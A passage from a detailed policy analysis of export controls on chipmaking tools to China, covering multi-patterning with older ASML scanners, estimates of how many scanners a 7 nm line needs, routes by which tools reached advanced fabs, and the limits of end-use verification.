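Sullivan and BIS presented the narrow design as a principle. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, broadly accepts that this was the original intent but argues that officials gradually extended the controls to large parts of the chip industry. *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, likewise describes a significant expansion under Biden. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly comparison with the Cold War embargo, reports early signs that the second Trump administration is expanding the controls further.

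Rhodium Group doubted from the start that the controls were narrow. Its paper *Freeze-in-Place* found both narrow and broad elements in the US strategy in October 2022. According to the paper's appendix, the tool rules were meant to "freeze in place" China's chip industry, and the countrywide list included mature technology. BIS partly conceded the point a year later when it removed the entry for cobalt-layer machines.

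McGuire's account makes the design look more like a compromise. He says that the administration wanted to deny China the ability to make any advanced chips, but that its controls let China keep buying some of the tools it needed to make them.

Two former Commerce Department officials disagreed about the "small yard, high fence" principle at a congressional hearing in July 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Needs Precision Controls, Not Meat Cleaver Entity List Approach* (2023). Nazak Nikakhtar called it too nuanced for the threat from China, while Christopher Padilla defended restricting only the latest three or four generations of chips. But Padilla agreed with her that military-civil fusion had made restrictions on particular Chinese users inappropriate.

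Padilla's position is consistent because "small yard, high fence" is a rule about which technologies to control, not which buyers to trust. A government can follow it by barring sales of a few tools to everyone in China, as BIS did with its countrywide list. Fab-specific rules cover tools that officials left off that list even though advanced fabs need them. The slogan doesn't explain why officials would control those tools fab by fab, but the wish to protect trade, mature chip supply and toolmakers' revenue does.

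## Why can many tools make both mature and advanced chips?

BIS left most chipmaking tools off its countrywide list because mature fabs use them too. The same tool can work for both mature and advanced chips because a node describes a whole production process, and one machine can be used in many processes. The most important example is ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion scanner that is common in mature fabs but that Chinese fabs can also use to make 7 nm chips. A large 7 nm production line would need only a small share of the immersion scanners that China bought in 2024.

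### One machine, many processes

A 7 nm logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper arguing for wider controls, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Only a dozen or so layers are fine enough to be difficult, and a fab can print many of the others with the machines a 28 nm fab uses. Even for its 3 nm chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses EUV on only a handful of layers and immersion scanners for most patterning steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

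Other tools also make both mature and advanced chips. Dry scanners, which are DUV machines without the layer of water, print coarse layers in both old and new chips. Fabs at every node need etchers to shape material, deposition tools to add it, and tools that measure whether one layer lines up with the next.

Companies can also reach the same node with different machines. TSMC and Intel made 7 nm products without EUV, according to TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. TSMC then used EUV for up to four layers in an improved version that packed in 15–20% more transistors (Shilov 2019, *TSMC*).

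ASML's NXT:1980i family of scanners includes the NXT:1980Di, launched in 2015, and a faster version now on sale, the NXT:1980Fi. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC used the 1980Di to develop its 7 nm process, and the South China Morning Post describes it as a workhorse for both mature and advanced production in China. ASML advertises the 1980Fi for "both advanced and mature semiconductor nodes" on its product page, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*.

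### How an older scanner prints finer lines

The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k₁ reflects how close the fab runs the printing process to its limit. An immersion scanner has a wavelength of 193 nm, a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a lowest practical k₁ of about 0.27, which gives a resolution of roughly 38 nm. Lines and the gaps between them can each be that narrow, so the smallest pitch, the distance from one line to the next, is about 76 nm. The finest layers of a 7 nm chip need a smaller pitch.

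Multi-patterning gets around the limit by building one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the lines in between. Graphien, an anonymous chip-industry veteran, says in the explainer *Litho World & Commerce* that a few critical layers at 7 nm needed three or four passes, more than anyone had previously attempted with immersion scanners.

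Another version, self-aligned patterning, leaves more of the work to other machines. The scanner prints a row of temporary ridges, and a deposition tool coats them with a thin film. An etcher removes the film except on the sides of the ridges, and the fab then removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls for every ridge, which doubles the number of lines. Repeating the process doubles it again. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026) puts the smallest pitch for this quadruple patterning at 20 nm, compared with 26 nm for a standard EUV scanner. Those limits apply to simple parallel lines. Real circuits also need cuts in the lines and connections between layers, which take further exposures.

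### The price in time, yield and money

Each new exposure has to land within a few nanometres of the last, and the error in its position is called overlay. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives the scanner's overlay as 1.6 nm or less if one machine prints both patterns, and 2.5 nm or less if the wafer moves between matched machines. Fabs normally accept the larger error because any scanner in a matched group can then take any wafer, so a breakdown does not stop the line.

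Graphien describes several ways for a fab to get better results from the same equipment. It can send each wafer back to the same scanner for the hardest layers. Scanners work more than 97% of the time, which limits the risk of depending on one machine. The fab can also run the scanner more slowly and take more measurements, or check each exposure before etching, then strip and reprint the bad ones. All of these methods use up capacity. For example, a fab that reprints 30% of its exposures needs about 30% more scanners for the same output.

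Repeated exposures are slow even when they go well. EUV scanners process 120–175 wafers an hour, and one EUV exposure typically replaces three or four DUV exposures, according to AnandTech's *TSMC: We have 50% of All EUV Installations*. An immersion DUV scanner running at 275 wafers an hour would finish a layer that needs three or four exposures on only 69–92 wafers an hour. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that, for the whole chip, Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

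Extra steps also create more chances for defects. TSMC tells customers that moving a design from its original 7 nm process to its 6 nm process improves yield (the share of chips that work), partly because the 6 nm process uses fewer masks, the patterned plates that scanners print from.

The cost of multi-patterning depends heavily on the node. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%, and argues that multi-patterning would make no economic sense for a company that can buy EUV. That is plausible at 5 nm but less so at 7 nm, where TSMC itself began with DUV alone. According to an analysis on the industry site SemiWiki, two DUV exposures are even much cheaper than a single EUV exposure. Another SemiWiki article predicts "spiraling costs" and tighter restrictions on chip design below 7 nm, but describes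 5 nm and even 3 nm as theoretically possible. A fab in China doesn't have the option of EUV, so it will weigh the cost of multi-patterning against going without the chips.

### How many scanners would a 7 nm line need?

A scanner running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour would make 275 × 24 × 365, or about 2.4 million, exposures a year. A production line that makes 20,000 wafers a month makes 240,000 wafers a year. The number of scanners it needs depends on how many immersion exposures each wafer takes.

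Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, forecast that 7 nm would take 34 steps with immersion scanners, or nine with EUV, according to a news report quoted in the 2014 forum thread *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. The figure of 34 may be too high, since ASML sells EUV machines. He also said that some layers might need 13 passes without EUV (eeNews Europe, *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*), far more than the three or four that Graphien reports. But 34 could also be too low for a Chinese fab, so the table includes two more cautious cases. One assumes 80 exposures, with every lithography step run on an immersion scanner. The other assumes that 12 of those 80 steps take four exposures each, for a total of 116.

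| Immersion exposures per wafer | Exposures a year for 20,000 wafers a month | Scanners needed at full speed | Scanners needed at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8.2 million | 4 | 7 |
| 80 | 19.2 million | 8 | 16 |
| 116 | 27.8 million | 12 | 24 |

China bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that number from ASML's worldwide sales of 129 immersion machines that year and China's 70% share, and McGuire gives the same total. Most were from the NXT:1980i family. Seven scanners would be about one in thirteen of that year's purchases, and even 24 would be little more than a quarter. China also has scanners from other years, and @lithos_graphein (2026) estimates in *Lithography War* that 350 advanced immersion scanners are in operation there.

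A line making 20,000 wafers a month would matter a great deal for AI. The American Enterprise Institute reports that Huawei wants 1.6 million logic dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2026. A 300 mm wafer fits about 60 dies of the largest size that the NXT:1980Di can print. Even if only ten per wafer worked, Huawei would need about 13,300 wafers a month, two-thirds of the line's output.

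Half speed is a reasonable allowance for downtime, reprinting and slow, careful alignment. According to catalogue text in the equipment directory eTesters, ASML's newest immersion scanners have processed more than 6,000 wafers in a day. That is about 90% of the theoretical maximum at 275 an hour. A fab pushing an older model to its limits would manage less.

Low yield raises the number of scanners needed to supply a given number of working chips. A fab where 20% of chips work must process four times as many wafers as one where 80% do. On the 34-exposure estimate, matching the output of 20,000 wafers a month at 80% yield would take 28 scanners running at half speed if yield were 20%, still less than a third of the 2024 purchases.

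A fab's other needs are the more serious limit. Multi-patterning requires many etching, deposition and measurement steps, and US rules bar American companies from supplying the tools for these steps to advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. AI processors also need advanced memory and packaging, which the American Enterprise Institute counts as separate bottlenecks. It puts China's current output at only 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. Since China has so many scanners, such low output suggests that other things are limiting production, or that most of the scanners actually make mature chips and memory.

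Even if officials correctly tracked twelve of every thirteen scanners sold to China in 2024, the rest could therefore supply a substantial 7 nm line. The calculation does not show that anyone diverted scanners to advanced production.

### Where could regulators draw the line?

Controls could depend on the node the buyer declares, which is close to the test in the current end-use rule. This test can be used for every type of tool and catches a fab that openly makes advanced chips, but it can miss one that lies or later changes its process. The order itself reveals little about the node, since a 28 nm fab and a 7 nm fab can both have good reasons to buy an NXT:1980i. McGuire says some new SMIC sites publicly described as 28 nm are moving well below that node.

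Regulators can apply a technical test without judging the buyer's honesty. Dutch and American rules use an overlay of 1.5 nm on a single machine as one dividing line. That threshold covers newer models such as the NXT:2000i, whose overlay error Raaijmakers (2021) gives as 1.4 nm. The NXT:1980Di falls just outside at 1.6 nm, although ASML (2015) announced a figure of 1.2 nm when it launched the machine.

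Overlay is a good measure of how well a scanner suits multi-patterning, but a fab can partly make up for worse overlay with the methods Graphien describes. Self-aligned patterning also makes precise overlay less important. A scanner's overlay can change after the sale, too. In a later article, *Lithography*, Graphien suggested that ASML could use software to reduce a scanner's accuracy for Chinese buyers and restore it if the rules changed. Chinese fabs have reportedly upgraded the wafer stages, optics and sensors of older ASML scanners through unofficial channels (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*).

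A higher limit would cover more machines. In October 2023 BIS added a band up to 2.4 nm, which includes the NXT:1980Di, but applied it only to advanced production. Graphien expected this to block 7 nm and 10 nm chips, but probably not 14 nm chips, which need only double patterning. The same limit applied to all of China would leave mature fabs with almost no immersion scanners to buy, because the 1980i family is the least advanced that ASML still makes. The American Enterprise Institute wants limits based on what a tool can do, and says these would not stop exports of every immersion scanner. But a limit that covers the 1980i would stop exports of all ASML's current immersion models, unless the company sold deliberately weakened versions.

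Whether a resolution limit covers a scanner depends on the value of k₁ that regulators use in the resolution formula. The US rule of October 2022 covered scanners with a resolution of 45 nm or less, but it set k₁ at 0.35, which gave immersion scanners an official resolution of 50 nm. The rule therefore did not cover these machines, even though they can print at 38 nm. The later Dutch and American rules set k₁ at 0.25, which lowers the official figure to about 36 nm and brings all immersion scanners under the limit. Dry scanners remain outside it because a lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so their resolution cannot go below about 48 nm.

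Resolution can distinguish immersion scanners from dry ones, but not the NXT:1980i from ASML's newer immersion models, which use the same wavelength and aperture. It also doesn't account for multi-patterning, because it describes a single exposure. The Dutch rule combined resolution with the overlay limit, so ASML could keep selling the 1980Di.

Wafer size applies to almost any tool that handles wafers, while overlay and resolution are measures for scanners and can't be used to classify an etcher or a cleaning machine. McGuire told Congress that advanced production exclusively uses 300 mm wafers, so a control on all 300 mm tools would cover every wafer-handling tool that an advanced fab needs to buy. Officials could check a tool's wafer size before it shipped, without relying on the buyer's account of its plans. But wafer size barely distinguishes advanced from mature production. Most fabs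 at 90 nm and below also use 300 mm wafers, and chipmakers first sold 90 nm chips in 2004.

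## How did tools sold for mature production reach advanced chipmakers?

Most of these tools arrived legally, as far as public records show. A toolmaker could sell to a fab that made mature chips and later moved to advanced ones, to a sister company of a listed chipmaker, or to the listed chipmaker itself with a BIS licence. Sales data and company records document all three kinds of sale but rarely show what a particular machine was used for.

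### The Select Committee's investigation

The fullest data come from *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP based on an 11-month bipartisan investigation. The committee asked the five toolmakers for their sales to China in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, and also examined Chinese company records and open sources. It gave each toolmaker a summary of the findings about it and took some of their comments into account. But it assumed the companies' figures were accurate and kept the underlying documents private, so outsiders cannot check the data behind its reasoning.

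The committee did not look for illegal activity or accuse any toolmaker of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law. Each toolmaker told the committee that it either complied fully with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

The five companies earned $38 billion from China in 2024, which was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. For four of the five, 45% of their China revenue over the three years came from companies that were "restricted" by February 2025. The Select Committee used that word for companies on any of three US government lists, and for their known affiliates. The lists are the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment, and a Defense Department list of companies with military ties. The last two don't require exporters to get a licence, so toolmakers could sell to some restricted companies without one, as the committee acknowledged.

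### The surge in scanner sales

ASML's sales changed more visibly than anyone's. The Select Committee calculated how much of the company's lithography output went to China, counting machines instead of revenue:

| ASML machines | China's share, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

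These shares rose at least partly because China bought more tools. McGuire says it bought 15 to 20 immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024.

Chinese fabs also switched to an older model after the Dutch government restricted ASML's better immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, in late 2023. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The 1980i scanners were ostensibly for mature fabs, but the Select Committee said that China "could be diverting them to advanced production".

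Part of the increase has more ordinary explanations. Some toolmakers told the committee that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, so they made up the revenue by filling Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. That explains a jump in deliveries better than a jump in new orders, and the committee reports that orders for the NXT:1980i rose. Chinese companies were also building many mature fabs. According to McGuire, almost 60% of the mature fabs that began production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. The rise in dry scanners, which cannot print a chip's finest layers, is also consistent with a general building boom. And a 28 nm fab that could no longer buy an NXT:2050i had good reason to order an NXT:1980i instead. The purchases gave China the means to expand 7 nm production, but they do not show that it used the scanners for that.

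### Mature fabs that move to advanced chips

If an unlisted mature fab moves to advanced chips, the tools it bought without a licence are already there.

SMIC's newest plants may be using tools sold for mature production to make advanced chips. McGuire believes that sites including Jingcheng in Beijing, Lingang in Shanghai and Xiqing in Tianjin are moving well below their declared 28 nm. He mentioned evidence for this but did not cite it. None of the three was on the Entity List when he testified in November 2025. Production below 28 nm is also not always advanced under US law, because a fab making 22 nm chips with flat transistors still counts as mature. McGuire may know more from his time in government than he can publish, but without that information the case against these sites is only a suspicion.

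The evidence about Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, is better. Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (March 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported that the group's contract chipmaking business, Huali, was preparing a 7 nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. The company's website described Fab 6 as a 28 nm and 22 nm plant. Huali had begun researching 7 nm chips there in 2025, and three of the sources said Huawei was collaborating on the technology. Biren, a Chinese designer of AI processors, was using the line to make prototypes. Huali planned to process a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

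In April, the Commerce Department responded with letters ordering several toolmakers to halt some shipments to Fab 6 and to a second Hua Hong plant, Fab 8a, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Freifeld, also of Reuters. Sources thought Fab 8a was still under construction, and believed that Lam, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. The end-use rule already required any supplier that knew Fab 6 was making advanced chips to get a licence, but after the letters, recipients could no longer say they were unsure whether it was. McGuire had publicly named Huali as a developer of 7 nm technology five months earlier, in November.

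Hua Hong is the clearest public case of an unlisted mature fab turning to advanced chips, but nobody has traced a particular imported machine to the 7 nm line. Reuters could not determine which major equipment suppliers were involved, though it reported that Chinese toolmakers, including Huawei-backed SiCarrier, had supported the research. Fab 6 was already making 28 nm chips, and much of that equipment also works at 7 nm, so Huali probably uses some of its older imported tools for the new process. ASML told Reuters it does not comment on deliveries. Hua Hong and Huawei did not respond to the report in March, and the three American toolmakers did not immediately respond in April.

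### Sister companies of listed chipmakers

While the affiliates rule is suspended, a toolmaker can sell to a listed chipmaker's sister company without a licence, unless BIS has also listed the sister or the toolmaker knows that the sister makes advanced chips. The law firm Kelley Drye's *White House Issues 1-Year Suspension for BIS 50% Rule Beginning November 10th* confirms that BIS's older standard treated sister companies, like subsidiaries, as legally distinct.

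The most important group of such companies has links to Huawei, which lost much of its access to foreign chips because of US controls. Huawei has invested in more than 60 Chinese semiconductor companies since 2019, and the Select Committee says it also directs a "clandestine network" of fabs that are independent on paper. The committee's main examples are four companies:

- Pengxinwei (PXW) concentrates on advanced logic chips. BIS listed it in December 2022.
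- SwaySure and Pengxinxu (PST) belong to the same Shenzhen government investment company as PXW. BIS did not list them until December 2024.
- SiEn, in the city of Qingdao, once held serious talks with Huawei about an investment. BIS listed it in December 2024 as well.

For two years, toolmakers could treat SwaySure and PST as ordinary customers even though BIS had already listed their sister company. SwaySure, PST and SiEn were all among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The Shenzhen investment company that owns the fabs also owns SiCarrier, which wants to replace the foreign toolmakers.

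Chinese company records support the claim of common ownership. The public evidence that Huawei directs the fabs is weaker. The committee cites reporting by the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg, but also posts on the Chinese website Baidu, including a question about whether SwaySure is related to Huawei. The committee also says that these fabs used American, Dutch and Japanese tools to build Huawei's chips, but it does not give the node for SwaySure, PST or SiEn, or identify any tool on an advanced line there. Shared state ownership alone is weak evidence of a link to Huawei, because majority state-owned companies provided 69% of the toolmakers' China revenue in 2024.

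McGuire names more companies that were still unlisted in November 2025. Some are Huawei-linked fabs, often across the street from listed ones. Another is GTX Semiconductor, which he says was created to get around the restrictions on its listed parent, the research organisation ICRD. The memory maker CXMT also has an unrestricted sister company, CXJD, which buys from all five toolmakers.

Lam Research's figures show how quickly sales could move to companies the US government had not yet restricted. The Select Committee reports the share of Lam's China revenue that came from customers already restricted at the time, and the share that came from all customers restricted by February 2025. The difference is the share from customers that were restricted only later.

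| Share of Lam's China revenue | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers already restricted at the time of sale | 29% | 7% |
| Customers restricted later, by February 2025 | 10% | 52% |
| All customers restricted by February 2025 | 39% | 59% |

Lam's sales to the whole group rose by $2 billion, from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Sales to customers restricted later rose by about $2.9 billion, from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. The committee says that Lam moved about $900 million away from restricted customers and $2 billion towards others, but the $2 billion is the net change for the whole group.

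The committee concluded that Lam "may have shifted" sales to companies standing in for its restricted customers. The timing fits, but other explanations are possible. For example, some of these customers may have been equipping new fabs. Tokyo Electron's share of China revenue from customers that were restricted later also rose, from about 23% to 30%, although US controls did not bind the company in most cases and so gave it less reason to redirect sales. Lam's share rose much more, so new construction may explain only part of Lam's increase.

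The other possible source of the increase is CXMT, an established memory maker that bought from four of the five toolmakers. The Defense Department named it as a Chinese military company in January 2025, early enough for the committee to count it as restricted. If Lam was one of the four, some of the increase came from a company that was not standing in for another buyer. The committee did not name the customers behind Lam's figures, so it is impossible to tell how much went to Huawei's network.

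Applied Materials has estimated the value of part of this trade. When BIS issued the affiliates rule in September 2025, Applied Materials (2025) told investors to expect about $600 million less revenue in fiscal 2026 because it would need licences for more of its Chinese customers. After the United States suspended the rule, Applied's executives confirmed that those sales could go ahead, Siddarth S and Kanchana Chakravarty reported for Reuters. The estimate covers parts and services as well as tools, and customers may use them for mature chips. It also excludes sales to companies whose only tie to a listed chipmaker is a shared owner that is not itself listed.

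### Sales under licence

BIS also approved many sales to SMIC itself. The Select Committee obtained the licensing records of two toolmakers, which it did not name, for sales to SMIC and its affiliates:

| Outcome of application | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
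| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 56% of the first company's requests and 59% of the second's. Among the applications it either approved or denied, the approval rates were 83% and 89%. BIS denied few applications, as one would expect from the lenient terms of SMIC's 2020 listing.

The records do not show what the licences were for. The committee thought the approved exports were very likely not advanced tools and may have been for mature production. But many tools for mature production can also be used at advanced nodes, so such an approval does not show where the machine ended up. The counts also do not measure the value of the trade, because one application can cover a single part or many machines, and the second company's applications usually covered several SMIC affiliates.

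In late 2025, some listed SMIC subsidiaries still had a more permissive licensing policy than their parent. McGuire gives SMIC's Tianjin and Suzhou companies as examples and says the policy let them continue to receive equipment. He fears that they could pass tools on to other fabs, but does not describe a case in which one did.

Licences were only one way to keep supplying SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, which settled an enforcement case in February 2026, reports that Applied Materials requested hundreds of licences between SMIC's listing and 2023. Over the same period, the company also shipped goods that it believed were outside US jurisdiction and continued to supply SMIC affiliates that were not on the list.

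### Tools on advanced lines

SMIC must be using imported scanners to make its 7 nm chips. According to the Select Committee, no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable DUV scanner by October 2025, and Reuters reports that SMIC uses ASML's immersion machines for its 7 nm process. This evidence does not show how SMIC got the machines. The company could buy them lawfully before the US added it to the Entity List in 2020, and ASML did not need American permission for most of its sales after that.

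SMIC also had a large stock of American tools before the controls began. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, SMIC paid Applied Materials about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020 for 180 machines, most of which did not need a licence. It installed all of them in its fabs, and many are still running. If it later used some of them for 7 nm chips, no fab-specific or countrywide control on new sales could have stopped it.

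The 2026 settlement concerned ion implanters, which fire ions into silicon. In spring 2020 Applied Materials began planning for possible restrictions on SMIC by moving part of its production to South Korea. Workers in Massachusetts partly built the machines and sent them to a Korean subsidiary with nearly all the remaining parts. The subsidiary finished and tested most of the equipment, then shipped it to SMIC. Applied had also asked BIS for licences to ship implanters directly, but it feared SMIC would turn to foreign suppliers while the applications were pending, which would cost Applied $112–150 million a year in implanter sales.

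Applied's compliance staff had concluded that the Korean work "substantially transformed" the machines and that US export rules therefore no longer applied. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. The company admitted 56 violations (54 shipments and two attempts) and agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the equipment. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, Applied said it was pleased to have settled and noted that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without action.

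This case comes closer than any other to tracing American tools to an advanced chipmaker. The SMIC companies that received the implanters included SMIC South China, which McGuire says has China's largest 7 nm production line. But the machines were not specific to any process node, and BIS did not say how many went to SMIC South China or which chips they helped to make.

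## Can anyone verify where a tool is installed in a Chinese fab?

Toolmakers usually know which building a machine first went into, because their own engineers often install it. It is much harder to confirm a few years later that the machine is still there and that the fab is not using it for advanced chips. A fab-specific rule depends on all of these facts, and the fab controls most of the evidence. American officials can visit only with the Chinese government's consent, and they check very few shipments.

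### The SMIC wafer bridge

At one SMIC site, knowing exactly where each tool is would not show whether it helps make advanced chips. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe an automated overhead track that carries wafers across a bridge between two of the company's fabs. One fab was on the Entity List and made advanced logic chips. The other could import tools usable for both mature and advanced chips because it officially ran only mature processes.

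SMIC could misuse a tool without moving it, by sending a half-finished 7 nm wafer over the bridge for one etching step in the unrestricted building and then bringing it back. An inspector would still find every machine at its declared address. Patel and colleagues do not document such a transfer, and the track could also carry mature-node wafers if both buildings made them. But they have good reason to call the two buildings effectively one fab, since a company gains little from a wafer track between production lines that share no work.

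In October 2024, BIS guidance still treated the two SMIC buildings connected by a bridge separately. Since December 2024, exporters have had to presume that both buildings make advanced chips, so officials no longer have to prove that wafers cross the bridge.

The presumption does not cover fabs that are merely close together. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin High-Tech, then unlisted, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, the listed chipmaker linked to Huawei. The two could exchange tools, or wafers in sealed boxes, without a bridge.

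### What the buyer declares

The simplest evidence is an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares where it will use a tool and what it will make. The seller keeps the statement and can show it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's guidance on judging customers, states that exporters have no general duty to "go behind" what a customer tells them if nothing looks suspicious.

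The guidance lists signs that a statement may be false, such as a customer that advertised advanced production before October 2022 or refused routine installation and maintenance. These signs can expose a careless buyer, but a seller has no reason to question a fab that claims to make 28 nm chips and orders an ordinary etcher.

An honest statement can also go out of date. Hua Hong could truthfully have described its Fab 6 as a 28 nm fab when it bought the first tools for it, but Reuters reported that the fab was preparing to make 7 nm chips in 2026. Annual confirmations would help, but BIS requires them only under its narrow exception for listed fabs that make mature chips.

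### Visits by American officials

BIS can send export control officers from American embassies and consulates to visit buyers and check that the goods are there and being used as declared. Its specialists first search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky exports. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, these end-use checks can also cover goods that needed no licence, which would include an etcher sold to a mature fab.

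The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts the checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | US exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.57 million | 84 |
| 2021 | 2.07 million | 84 |
| 2022 | 2.02 million | 62 |
| 2023 | 1.91 million | 238 |
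| 2024 | 1.79 million | 174 |

In 2024 BIS selected about one export in 10,000 for a check. That ratio understates the effort, because most exports are harmless and BIS picks the risky ones, so tool sales are a more useful comparison. SMIC paid Applied Materials an average of about $7.8 million per machine between 2016 and 2020. At that price, the $20 billion of tools that McGuire says the three American toolmakers sold to China in 2024 would be more than 2,500 machines. If BIS had used all 174 checks on tools, with one machine per check, it would have seen about 7% of them. An officer inside a fab could look at several machines, but BIS also has to check many other kinds of goods.

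BIS does not say how many of its officers work in China. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 88% of them by export control officers, but gives no separate figure for China.

### Beijing's control over visits

American officers need China's commerce ministry to arrange their visits on the mainland. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, told the Senate that Beijing had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. The Inspector General's figures show some checks for that period, probably because they include Hong Kong and count checks that BIS approved, including some that never took place.

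Under a policy BIS announced on 7 October 2022, the day it issued the chip rules, it generally begins adding a company to its Unverified List if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days. The list names companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. If the government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS moves the company to the Entity List, according to the legal summary *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. Because Chinese companies are penalized for their government's refusal, they have a reason to press officials to cooperate.

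BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day, including YMTC, a leading Chinese maker of NAND chips (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List*, 2022). For companies already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately (Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*).

Checks then resumed, and BIS had completed more than 130 in China by January 2024 (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)). The threat of listing probably helped, but China was also ending its coronavirus lockdowns, and Axelrod said cooperation had improved since then (The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024)). Delays continued, and Kurland (2024), testifying for BIS, said the agency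 had added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List in 2023 because they failed to schedule checks in time.

The policy has less force against companies already on the Entity List, which have less to lose by refusing a visit. During a visit, an officer can find a machine and read its serial number, but can't tell by looking at an etcher whether the wafers inside are for 28 nm or 7 nm chips. The officer would need process records or sample chips for that. The fab also has time to prepare while the ministry arranges the visit.

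BIS has also failed to complete or follow up on some of its checks. Of the 642 in the audit, 99 stayed open for months or years, and BIS never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff did not put the Chinese parties on an internal watch list until the auditors intervened. Managers learned of the backlog from the audit, partly because the tracking software could not alert them to overdue cases.

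The public version of the audit does not show which goods the 23 missed checks covered. The goods were worth $1.75 million in total, much less than the average price SMIC paid for one Applied machine, so they probably did not include a new production tool. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations but objected that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that the checks are still BIS's main way to verify that buyers have not diverted goods.

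### Service engineers and machine data

A toolmaker's service engineers see far more than a visiting official does. They return to the same machines for years and would notice if one were missing or altered. In 2023, BIS cited toolmakers' staff in Chinese fabs as a safeguard against diversion.

BIS guidance warns that a company may be liable for what a single employee knows, so if an engineer notices 14 nm production in a supposedly mature fab, the toolmaker can no longer claim it didn't know. Since December 2024, BIS's red flags have included requests to service a machine that may have lacked a required licence, or one that a third party has altered for more advanced work.

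American engineers can no longer work in the Chinese fabs where their observations would be most useful. McGuire says that US companies stopped all on-site and remote support at advanced fabs after the restrictions on US persons. This denied the fabs expert help, but it also removed people who could have seen which tools were installed there. Engineers from allied companies still work at those fabs, including SMIC and Huawei sites, but most of the American rules do not bind them. American engineers can still work in unlisted mature fabs, where they might notice a tool being removed, although a toolmaker that reports a customer risks losing that customer's business.

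Spare parts are harder to track than whole machines because a part in a shared repair centre could go to any of several fabs. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that the company had applied for US licences covering its Chinese repair subsidiaries together with the chipmakers SwaySure and SiEn. BIS had not approved any of these applications when the committee reviewed them.

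Machine data might reveal more than a visit. A scanner's records could show how many wafers it processed and how often it exposed the same layer. Frequent repeat exposures would suggest multi-patterning, which 7 nm logic chips need much more than 28 nm ones. An etcher's records would be harder to interpret, because fabs at every node use etchers for many different steps.

Getting access to a machine's data is difficult. A fab has good commercial reasons to keep its production settings secret, and it can disconnect a machine from outside networks or edit the records before handing them over. The red-flag guidance does not call for exporters to collect machine data. A toolmaker could make access a condition of sale or service, but a Chinese fab could then turn to a competitor that did not.

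### Satellite images and sales records

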